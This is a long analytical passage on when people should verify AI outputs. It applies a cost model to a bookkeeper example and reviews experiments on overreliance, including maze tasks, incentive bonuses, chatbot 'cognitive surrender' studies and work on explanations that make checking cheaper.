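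### When other people bear the loss

The charity uses the donation records to prepare the tax receipts it sends to donors. Suppose that an error in the script would waste 1,000 minutes in total, of which the bookkeeper would spend only 100 on corrections, and donors and colleagues would lose the other 900. V is again 6 minutes, and p is 0.1.

For her, a check saves 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4 minutes on average, so she skips it. For everyone together, it saves 0.1 × (1,000 − 60) = 94 minutes. The table shows how many minutes each party loses on average.

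| | Bookkeeper | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Check | 12 | 0 | 12 |

She saves herself two minutes by not checking, but other people lose 90. She has estimated every quantity correctly, so better information about the AI would not change her choice. She would start checking only if she bore more than 120 of the 1,000 minutes.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that it concerns only what is rational for the person deciding. But this makes the conclusion much weaker, because a manager or a donor has no reason to approve of a choice on that basis alone. A better reply is to include everyone's losses in L and redo the comparison. Accepting the output unchecked is still best for everyone when the total loss is small, as with a rough chart that one colleague will glance at.

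Users may already give some weight to other people's losses. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 52.2% of respondents said they double-check that AI-generated information is accurate before sharing it with others, slightly fewer than the 58.5% who said they do so for their own information. These answers don't show whether users give those losses enough weight.

The sum should also include the time other people spend checking. If the bookkeeper sends an unchecked file to 20 colleagues and each spends 6 minutes checking it, they spend two hours in total on a check she could have done in 6 minutes. But the recipient is sometimes better placed to check. A donor can tell within seconds that the amount on her receipt is wrong, while the bookkeeper would have to look it up. If donors catch most errors before they file their taxes, L is lower for everyone and the bookkeeper has less reason to check.

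### Checking a sample

When the bookkeeper checks one script, she also learns something about the others. This is useless if she needs only one script, but it can be very valuable if she needs hundreds.

Spot-checking means checking a sample of outputs to estimate the error rate of the rest. Suppose a user checks 30 scripts at random and finds no errors. If one script in ten were faulty, the chance of finding none in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks approximates this upper limit, which is about 3% after 100 such checks.

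The charity has 300 local branches, each of which keeps its records in a different format and needs its own script. An error wastes 500 minutes, a check takes 50, and writing a script by hand takes 60. The bookkeeper thinks there is a 90% chance that the AI is good at this job, with 2% of its scripts faulty, and a 10% chance that it is bad at it, with 30% faulty. Her average estimate of the error rate is therefore 4.8%.

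Checking one script takes 50 minutes and saves about 21 on average, so she should accept it unchecked, with an expected loss of 24 minutes. If she accepts all 300 scripts unchecked, the expected loss is 7,200 minutes.

Now suppose she checks 30 of them first. This takes 1,500 minutes, plus an average of about 86 to rewrite the faulty ones. Thirty checks will almost always show whether the error rate is 2% or 30%. If it is 2%, she accepts the other 270 scripts, with an expected loss of 10 minutes each. If it is 30%, she writes them herself, which takes 60 minutes each. The remaining scripts therefore account for 4,050 minutes on average, bringing the total to about 5,640. She saves around 26 hours, even though checking would not be worthwhile for a single script. With these figures, checking 30 scripts first saves time in any batch of more than about 126.

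The calculation depends on the sample resembling the rest. If she checks the first 30 scripts, and the branches with the messiest records come last, she will underestimate the error rate. A clean sample of name-sorting scripts is weak evidence about tax calculations, for the reason Vafa and colleagues found. A new version of the AI may also have a different error rate. Missed errors also weaken the result. If her checks find only 80% of errors, 30 scripts that pass put the error rate below about 12%.

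A sample of 30 is also too small to justify skipping a quick check. With V at 6 minutes and L at 500, she should accept unchecked scripts only if the error rate is below about 1.4%. She would need around 220 clean checks to establish that, so she might as well check every script she uses. A sample of 30 is also unlikely to reveal an error that happens once in a thousand scripts, which is a serious weakness if that error would be ruinous.

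*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a Lehigh University course that teaches students to match their checking to the task. When a general chatbot produces references from memory, students check every one, because the course puts the rate of invented details at 30% to 50%. When a specialised tool extracts information from papers it has access to, they check a 25% stratified sample, dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each.

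Matching checking effort to the error rate fits the cost model, but checking a fixed percentage of outputs does not. A sample's reliability depends mainly on how many outputs it contains. A quarter of 400 outputs is 100, and if all are correct, the error rate is below about 3%. A quarter of 20 is five, and if all five are correct, eight of the 20 could still be wrong. The 25% rule is the course's own guideline, and Gogovi does not report a test of it.

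### Skipped checks and the skill of checking

Checking may also be a form of practice. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein accepts that skipping checks is often efficient, given the effort they take, but argues that people who skip them lose the ability to check. In his example, a hiring manager lets an AI summarise and rank job applications. Over time she reads fewer of them herself and becomes less certain what a strong candidate looks like. She may then not notice when the AI invents a detail or overlooks an unusual career.

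In the cost model, this would raise V and D over time and lower d. A check would then also help keep later checks quick and effective. With V at 50, p at 0.1 and L at 500, a check saves the bookkeeper 44 minutes, 6 fewer than it takes. It would still be worthwhile if the practice it gave her saved more than 6 minutes on later work.

Stein wrote his opinion essay with the help of AI tools, and it contains no measurements of lost skill. There is better evidence that people need knowledge to find and correct errors. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, on questions students had felt sure about, the model initially persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they had felt least sure about, it was about equally persuasive either way. The researchers think students knew too little about those questions to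 detect a false argument.

Knowing that an answer is doubtful isn't enough either. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants became better at judging which answers were likely to be wrong when the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence. But their own final answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to correct the model's mistakes.

These results show why losing the skill would matter, but not whether skipping checks causes the loss or how fast it happens. Gogovi reports that students felt much more able to detect invented content after the course, but the participants who rated their own expertise highly showed that feeling able to detect it doesn't mean a person will.

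Someone can accept that the skill fades and still argue that not every skill is worth keeping. The bookkeeper loses nothing by forgetting how to write or read a script if she will never need to again. Otherwise, she can practise on a sample of the AI's scripts, but at an error rate of 1%, a sample of 30 contains no errors about three times in four. She then can't tell whether she would still recognise a faulty script. To find out, she could ask a colleague to plant errors in some of the scripts.

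### A simulation of people who copy each other

People also learn how much to check by watching their colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) studies this with an agent-based model, a simulation in which 400 simple decision-makers (agents) follow set rules and influence each other. Each agent faces a series of 100 tasks. On each task, it has the same three options as the bookkeeper and usually picks whichever looks best given the AI's apparent quality and the effort involved.

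Agents revise their view of the AI as they go. An agent that verifies an answer learns how good it was, while one that accepts an answer unchecked gets a weaker and overly favourable impression of the answer's quality. In some runs, agents also see how often their neighbours accept answers unchecked, which makes doing the same more attractive. As Biswas strengthened this influence, the share of agents verifying fell from 29% to almost zero, although the AI and the tasks stayed the same.

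Biswas then tried three remedies in a setting with a poor AI and hard tasks. The main measure was regret, or how much worse agents do on average than if they always chose the best option given the AI's true quality. Biswas prefers regret to counting accepted errors because even a person who always chooses the best option will accept some wrong answers.

| Setting | Agents who verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
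| Agents see unchecked acceptance | 4% | 0.22 |
| Checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| Influence of unchecked acceptance is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
| Agents also see neighbours verifying | 100% | 0.07 |

Lowering the verification cost tripled the share of agents who verified, but regret did not fall. Making verification visible led all agents to verify and cut regret by about two-thirds. Biswas concludes that lowering the cost does little on its own while people see others accepting answers unchecked.

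The comparison between visible checking and easier checking is uneven. When all of an agent's neighbours verify, the visibility setting makes verifying more attractive by one point, which is the difference between a right and a wrong answer in this model. Easier checking saves an agent at most 0.15 points per task. Visible checking produces full verification only when its influence is above a threshold, and weaker settings had a partial effect.

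Regret rose slightly when verification cost fell, but this doesn't necessarily mean that agents were worse off. A lower verification cost improves the best available option, so an agent that keeps accepting answers unchecked falls further short of that option while doing no worse than before. In a sensitivity analysis of the same setting, Biswas varied the model's parameters and found that verification cost mattered most for regret.

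Biswas did not fit the model to data on real users. In the model, the AI's quality and each agent's neighbours stay fixed, and the strength of social influence is an assumption. Biswas presents the results as hypotheses and suggests testing them with a workplace experiment that varies whether people see their colleagues checking.

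## Experiments on whether people weigh the cost of checking

Even if skipping checks is often rational, people may skip them out of a habit of deferring to the AI, or for some other reason, without weighing the effort of checking against the risk of an error. Experimenters can't observe this weighing directly, but they can make checking easier or give errors worse consequences and see whether people accept fewer wrong outputs.

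### The maze studies

In five studies with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether people weigh the cost of checking an AI's answer. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was real, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working without it in pilot tests. During training, participants found out after each maze whether their answer was right, so they could notice that the AI made mistakes. They got no feedback during the test.

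The mazes were 10×10 (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). Some participants saw only the AI's suggestion and had to solve the maze to check it, so V was about the same as D. Others also saw the AI's route as an explanation. In one version, the route was a highlighted line on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so participants could check the suggestion by following it. In another version, the route was a list of moves beside the maze ("left, up, right" and so on), which took more effort to follow.

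Study 1 (340 people) compared the suggestion alone with the highlighted route. The researchers reasoned that highlighting saves little effort on a maze people can solve at a glance, so they predicted it would reduce overreliance on medium and hard mazes but not on easy ones. Study 2 added 170 people who saw the written route and compared them with the people who had seen the highlighted one. Study 4 had 114 people work on hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

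The table gives the main results as coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, so they show the direction of a difference better than its size. A positive coefficient means more overreliance in the condition named first. The researchers count a difference as notable if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Study | Mazes | Comparison | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
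| 1 | medium and easy | medium minus easy, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| 1 | easy | no explanation minus highlighted | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | medium | no explanation minus highlighted | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | hard | no explanation minus highlighted | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | medium | written minus highlighted | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | hard | written minus highlighted | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
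| 4 | hard | 1 cent minus 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |
| 4 | hard | no explanation minus highlighted | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |

Most of the predictions held. People accepted more wrong suggestions when the maze was larger, and fewer when the route was easy to follow or when a correct answer earned them more. Highlighting reduced overreliance on hard mazes in Study 1 and again in Study 4.

Contrary to the prediction, highlighting made no notable difference on medium mazes. The researchers suggest that those mazes were not hard enough. Study 1 may also have been too small to detect a modest effect, since in Study 2 the highlighted route reduced overreliance on medium mazes compared with the written one.

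The researchers predicted that highlighting would make no difference on easy mazes, and they count that result as a success too. But its interval includes an effect as large as the one on hard mazes, so the data don't show that the prediction was right. They also expected the benefit of highlighting on hard mazes to depend on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, but found no sign of this.

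### Effort or ability?

Larger mazes take more effort to check, and their errors are harder to find. The researchers kept only easy mazes that all six testers had solved, and only medium and hard mazes that at least one tester had got wrong. Someone who tried equally hard on every maze would therefore still miss more of the AI's errors on the larger ones. In the cost model, the larger mazes raised V and lowered d, while highlighting lowered V and raised d. The researchers counted the errors people accepted but not how often people checked, so their results can't separate the two effects.

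Study 3 tested two more versions of the highlighted route on hard mazes. In one, the line stopped where the AI went through a wall, and in the other, the line turned blue after the wall. Overreliance fell to 0% with the blue line, which made checking very quick but also practically revealed when the AI was wrong. Only 15 people saw this version, so the true share of people who would sometimes accept a wrong answer could still be as high as 18%. The version where the line stopped, seen by 16 people, reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but not clearly compared with ordinary highlighting.

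Study 4 avoids this problem because it varied the bonus, and so the cost of an error, while keeping the mazes and explanations the same. It provides the best evidence in the series that people respond to costs and benefits. Participants earned a base payment of $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If the AI is wrong one time in five, accepting its answer loses an average of 10 cents at the high bonus, equal to 30 seconds' pay, and a fifth of a cent at the low bonus, equal to less than a second's pay.

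Someone who cared only about pay and time should therefore have accepted nearly everything at the low bonus, and everything in the first three studies, which paid no bonus. Many participants clearly had other reasons to look for errors, and a few told the researchers that they enjoyed the mazes. This makes it hard to work out how much checking would have been best for them.

### Putting a price on effort

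Study 5 (76 people) used effort discounting, which measures how much pay a person will give up to avoid effort. A participant chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and an easier one that also came with an explanation, for 50. Choosing the harder maze raised the next offer for the easier one, and choosing the easier maze lowered it. After five choices, the value she placed on the explanation was 100 credits minus the final offer, so a final offer of 70 would mean that she would give up 30 credits to have it.

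People valued highlighted routes 17 credits more on medium mazes than on easy ones (95% interval 5 to 29). On medium mazes, they valued highlighted routes 19 credits more than written ones (10 to 28). A hundred credits on a medium maze were worth 10 cents, so the 19-credit difference was worth just under 2 cents, or about six seconds' work at the basic rate of pay.

The formula printed in the paper doesn't quite match this procedure, because it raises the offer after a second easy choice in a row. This may be a misprint. If the experiment used the formula as printed, nobody could have recorded a value above about 67 credits.

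The study shows that when an experimenter asks people to choose, they will pay a little for an explanation that saves them work. They may not weigh the price against the work saved when deciding whether to accept an answer. They may also have wanted the explanation for reassurance rather than to check the answer.

### An earlier attempt with text

Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues preregistered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The researchers saw no large effect and stopped both studies well short of the planned number of participants, so they don't report the figures.

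The researchers think that five paragraphs were too easy. Many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words, including at least 17 of the 57 who saw the hard version without an explanation in the second study. Their explanation is reasonable, and studies that stopped early are weak evidence either way. But the researchers found their effect after switching from a task that resembles checking a language model's answer against a source to one whose difficulty they could control better.

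### Paying people to solve the task themselves

Holstein and colleagues changed the reward instead of the difficulty. In their model, people accept advice partly to avoid the effort of solving the task, so a bonus for solving it should make them accept advice less often. They tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each participant saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or moved to another screen to choose a category.

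One group earned 6p for each correct answer, however they reached it. A second group earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a fixed bonus of 3p if they had chosen it themselves. A third group earned 3p for each correct answer, plus a targeted bonus of 6p if they had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence on that photograph was low.

The researchers selected ten photographs on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, ten on which the AI was better, and ten on which people were better. The table shows how often participants accepted suggestions without attempting the task and how often their final answers were correct.

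| Photographs | Accepted: no bonus | Accepted: fixed | Accepted: targeted | Correct: no bonus | Correct: fixed | Correct: targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Equal | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI better | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People better | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

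Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance. The first row probably exaggerates the drop, because the researchers gave more weight to participants whose behaviour varied less, which favours people who almost never accepted. A simple average of the other three rows gives acceptance rates of 48%, 21% and 33%.

The targeted bonus raised accuracy most where people were better than the AI, from 49.9% to 57.3%. The evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence on acceptance. The paper reports effect sizes of 0.25 for this gain and 0.09 for the overall gain in accuracy. It calls both gains highly significant, but neither effect size would be statistically significant in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, and the test statistic for the overall gain is about ten times what its effect size implies.

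The bonuses also made people turn down suggestions when the AI was better, which Holstein and colleagues describe as underreliance. Even so, accuracy on those photographs went up. One reason may be that participants could read the suggestion, choose to solve the task, and then enter the AI's answer to collect the bonus, as some said they did. People who chose to solve the task matched the AI's answer 45.4% of the time with the fixed bonus, 31.8% with the targeted one and 17.3% with none. Some of these matches must be honest agreement, since the group without a bonus had nothing to gain by copying.

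People offered the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and finished fewer photographs, averaging 23.6 compared with 25.4 for people without a bonus. Multiplying by overall accuracy gives about 15 correct answers with the targeted bonus and 16 without a bonus. An employer who wanted the most correct answers in five minutes might prefer to pay no bonus.

### Experiments with a chatbot

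Shaw and Nave's three experiments on "cognitive surrender", with 1,372 participants in total, were closer to ordinary use of a language model than the experiments with mazes and photographs. People worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p, but many people say 10p, which would make the bat £1.10 and the total £1.20.

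Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a confident explanation each time. In the first experiment (359 people), participants with the chatbot used it on just over half the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% of the puzzles it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% of those it was set to answer incorrectly.

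Following a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone skipped the check. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those who followed the chatbot would have given the same answer without it, and others may have checked its explanation and found it convincing. But people with a faulty chatbot were less accurate, which shows that it misled some of them.

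In the third experiment (450 people), one group earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants asked the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were not simply more suspicious of all its answers.

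This fits the idea that people choose how much effort to put in, but the experiment cannot show which change mattered. The rewards raised L, while the feedback changed people's estimate of p by helping them learn that the chatbot was often wrong. Li and Steyvers found that feedback alone can teach people when to reject an AI's answers. Participants with rewards and feedback also did much better on a puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot (64.2% compared with 42.4%), so some of the improvement came from trying harder or thinking better in general.

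Shaw and Nave emphasise that surrender persisted, since people given rewards and feedback still followed most of the wrong answers. They think the chatbot's fluent answers carry an authority that makes people less wary, beyond any wish to save effort. The results on confidence partly support this, because someone who knowingly skips a check to save effort has no reason to become much surer of the answer. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77.0% confident on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. With a faulty chatbot on half the puzzles, those who had it got about 51% right, only five points more than people working alone.

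However, participants in the first experiment earned nothing extra for correct answers. For someone who wanted only to finish, following the chatbot took the least effort, even if it was wrong half the time. Across the three experiments, participants with higher scores on a reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers, which also fits either account. They may have been less inclined to surrender, or they may have found the puzzles easier to check.

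### Time pressure

A deadline makes each minute spent checking harder to spare, so people who weigh the cost of checking should check less. In their second experiment (485 people), Shaw and Nave gave about half the participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. The researchers expected the deadline to increase reliance on the chatbot.

The deadline didn't clearly change how much people relied on the chatbot. People with a deadline used it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, and they followed about as many of its wrong answers (72.3% compared with 74.6%). They were less accurate, with or without the chatbot's help. On a puzzle without the chatbot, 32.6% of people with a deadline got the right answer, compared with 46.9% of the others.

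When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that a deadline made people more likely to follow a wrong answer than to replace it with the right one. But the estimate was very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 3.19 and a 95% interval from 1.03 to 9.88. A 30-second deadline is also an awkward test of the cost model, because typing a question to a chatbot and reading its reply takes time, so the deadline made using the AI harder as well as checking it.

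Professionals under time pressure may look for evidence that takes less time to evaluate. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians said they had no time to study an AI's explanation for each patient and asked instead for proof that the tool had been clinically validated. In the cost model, they were asking for better information about p, which a clinician can get once and use for many patients.

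### When people could say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro let participants decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the AI would almost always get wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

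Three further experiments added stakes for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In the first experiment (812 people), participants with stakes asked for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for those without, and gave more correct answers (17% compared with 10%), but they almost never declined. In the next experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, and the share who declined despite having the AI rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of stakes on declining, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

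The payments allow people's choices to be compared with the best choice. In the experiment with 812 people, participants who had both stakes and the AI were right about 17% of the time and declined about 2% of the time, so they lost more than 6 cents per question on average. Declining every question would have lost them nothing. The stakes changed their behavior in the right direction, but by much too little.

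Yet the same people reported 73.5% confidence in their answers. If they had been right that often, answering would have gained them nearly 5 cents per question. Their choice made sense given that confidence, so the result is consistent with people weighing costs but badly misjudging p. It is equally consistent with an uncritical habit of following the AI. The researchers had also picked questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so participants had little reason to expect it to be so unreliable.

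### Responding to costs and choosing well

Most of these experiments compare only two levels of a cost or reward, which makes it hard to tell whether people check the right amount. Suppose three bookkeepers can each check a script in 50 minutes, with D at 60 and p at 0.1. The first starts checking when an error would lose her 200 minutes, the second at 560 and the third at 2,000. All three accept a script when the loss is 100 minutes and check it when the loss is 3,000, so an experiment with only those two losses would show that they respond to the stakes but not that their thresholds differ.

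Only the bookkeeper who starts checking when an error would lose 560 minutes minimises the total time she can expect to lose. The one who starts at 200 checks when an error would lose 400 minutes, so she spends 56 minutes on average to avoid an expected loss of 40. The one who starts at 2,000 doesn't check when an error would lose 1,000 minutes, so she accepts an expected loss of 100 minutes that she could have reduced to 56.

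People also respond to things other than costs. In pilot tests for the maze studies, small interface changes, such as adding a progress bar or naming the AI, affected the results, even though a name doesn't make a maze easier to check or an error more costly. The researchers chose the most neutral version of each feature. That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of costs, but it means the studies can't show how much costs matter compared with everything else that affects people's reliance on an AI.

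In a stricter test, the experimenter would tell participants how often the AI is wrong and how much they would lose from an error. Participants could use a check that always finds the error but takes ten seconds for some people and a minute for others. The experimenter could then record who checked and compare each choice with the one that minimizes average losses, counting the time spent checking.

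## When explanations make checking cheaper

In the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions on hard mazes when they could follow a highlighted route. Most other explanations researchers have tested did little to improve people's decisions. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the AI arrived at its answer.

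The most common kind of explanation shows which parts of the input influenced the AI most. For a loan application, these might be the applicant's income and past defaults. A loan officer can learn from such an explanation what the AI took into account, but not whether the applicant will repay.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation helps a person check the answer. Suppose one program picks the exit of a maze and a second program then draws a route to it. The route doesn't describe how the first program chose the exit, but anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of all the weights in a large statistical model would be faithful, but nobody could use it to check a loan decision.

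One test of an explanation is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Requiring them to do better than just the person alone is a weaker test. In several studies, explanations raised people's accuracy, but the AI was far more accurate than the people, so anything that made them agree with it more often would also have raised their accuracy.

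The accuracy figures from the maze studies show how verification could produce complementary performance. A person who can't check the AI's answers gets 80% of the mazes right if she follows every answer and 83.5% if she solves the mazes herself. If she could spot every wrong answer and solved those mazes with her usual accuracy, she would get 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.835, or about 97%, right.

### Slow to find, quick to check

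Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate, a term from computer science for information that makes an answer quick to check. One of their examples is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 20 points has 3²⁰ possible colourings, or about 3.5 billion. But if the network has 40 connections, checking a given colouring takes at most 40 comparisons.

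Similarly, checking a route drawn through a maze takes a person much less effort than finding one, because they only have to follow a single line instead of exploring dead ends. The comparison is loose, since a computer can solve a maze quickly.

The check is also one-sided. In Fok and Weld's version of the task, the AI says whether any route connects the entrance to the exit. A legal route proves that one does. A route that crosses a wall proves only that this route fails, because there may be another. If the AI's answer is "no", it has no route to draw at all. (It could highlight an unbroken wall between the entrance and the exit, which would settle the matter.)

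A person who finds a bad route must therefore solve the maze herself to learn the answer. In the basic cost model, she spends D after a check only if the AI was wrong. With a one-sided check, she also spends it when the AI gave the right answer but drew a bad route.

Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a matter of degree. They expect that a maze route missing its last 10% would still save enough work to help. When the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, they suggest that drawing one route would help little, but drawing the shortest route to each exit would be enough.

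These are conjectures, and the last one is doubtful. A person can compare the lengths of three drawn routes, but she can't tell by looking whether each is the shortest route to its exit. If the AI has missed a shortcut, the comparison will mislead her.

### A birthplace and a film review

The same style of explanation can let readers verify an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld use highlighted text as an example. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, an AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in an encyclopedia article that gives his birthplace. A reader who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading only that sentence.

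In the other task, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. The reviewer was wowed by the special effects and found the theme engaging, so the highlights look convincing. But the review goes on to criticise the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. The reader has to read the whole review to find out that the label is wrong, and that is the task she gave the AI, so V is about the same as D.

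Highlights can still expose a bad reason. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor should doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, as with the film review. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

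### Twenty-nine results

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they recorded whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Explanation enabled verification? | Beat both | Beat both, but also did so without explanations | Did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

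The five successes came from the mazes, a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI.

Two of the three results in the middle column come from Bansal, Wu, Fok, Weld and colleagues (2021), who tested highlighted words as explanations on a sentiment task and written reasons on logic questions. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but this was also true when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations added no clear benefit. This also shows that complementary performance doesn't require verification, because a person can gain from knowing when the AI is likely to be right.

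In a study by Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), people judged the fat content of food with help from an AI that showed which features most influenced its predictions, but they did not achieve complementary performance. A later paper by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing cites this study and another as evidence that explanations had not solved overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people still made worse decisions on average than they would have made without it.

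Buçinca and colleagues argue that explanations failed because people didn't think carefully about each one. According to Fok and Weld, careful thought would not have helped much, because the explanations contained little that could confirm or refute the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly suggest that some explanations failed because they didn't make checking easy enough.

The split in the table is almost certainly not due to chance. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 29 results, they would have matched the five "yes" labels about once in 119,000 tries. But Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves, in a paper arguing for the pattern, and they don't describe how they did it.

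Some of the labels are debatable. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with help from an AI's arguments. People could interact with the AI in the study that succeeded but not in the one that failed. Fok and Weld judge that the arguments enabled verification only in the successful study. They may be right, since a person who can interact with an AI can ask it to point to the relevant passage. But someone who didn't know the results might have given both studies the same label.

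They also cite two studies in which explanations improved decisions by exposing glaring errors in the AI's reasoning, though the explanations didn't confirm the right answer. One is the third result in the table's middle column, where they call the explanations' contribution unclear, and the other isn't in the table. The table is better read as an illustration of the thesis than as a test of it.

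### When readers are unsure of the answer

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that their explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This looks like the reverse of the maze result.

The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They first classified some biographies alone, then others with an AI's suggestion. For 97 participants, the AI also highlighted the words that counted most for and against its suggestion. In the second part, the AI was right on 14 biographies and wrong on five, and participants got no feedback.

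The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

1 − (a − 0.2)/0.8.

The score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. If 60% choose the same answer, it is 0.5. The score doesn't depend on whether the most common answer is correct.

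The study used 14 biographies that the AI got wrong. The table shows the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models converted into percentages for a typical participant.

| Biographies | Gave the AI's wrong answer: no AI | AI only | AI and highlights | Correct: no AI | AI only | AI and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% | 93% | 78% | 86% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% | 57% | 43% | 49% |
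| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% | 34% | 18% | 20% |

Highlights reduced agreement with the wrong suggestion from 21% to 13% on easy biographies but made almost no difference on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy decisions and more overreliance on hard ones. With or without highlights, people did worse with the faulty AI than without it at every level of difficulty.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect of highlights on agreement changed significantly with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on correct answers did not (p = 0.118). The two groups did not differ significantly at any level of difficulty, even on the easy biographies. The study also used only three easy and three hard biographies, so one unusual text could affect the result.

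The hard biographies have another problem. They were meant to be cases where people would disagree with the AI if left alone, so that agreement would indicate reliance. But about half of the participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI on these biographies before seeing its answer. One biography described a woman who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The AI classified her as a professor, but the dataset labeled her a psychologist. A reader probably could not have verified that label from the text.

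### Saving effort and supplying knowledge

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks are hard in different ways. A hard maze takes a long search, but it has one clear answer, and anyone can recognise a legal route. The biographies all take similar effort to read, and the hard ones are hard because several answers look plausible. Highlighting a route removes most of the search, but highlighting words in a biography doesn't show a reader how to choose between "professor" and "psychologist".

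Fok and Weld cite a similar distinction from psychological research on groups. Laughlin and Ellis found that a group solving a mathematical problem needs only one member who has the right answer and can demonstrate it to the others. For this to work, the problem must contain enough information to settle the answer, and the others must know enough to recognise a correct solution. A maze meets both conditions. A loan application fails the first, and a script fails the second if the reader can't program.

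In the cost model, a check is worth at most pd(L − D). Suppose the AI's notes on a script point the bookkeeper to the few lines where an error is likely, which cuts the checking time V from 50 minutes to 15. If p is 0.1, L is 400 minutes, D is 60 minutes and she finds 80% of errors (d = 0.8), a check saves her about 27 minutes on average, which justifies spending 15 minutes on it but not 50. If she barely understands the code and finds only 10% of errors, a check saves her 3.4 minutes on average, so it isn't worth 15 minutes even with the notes.

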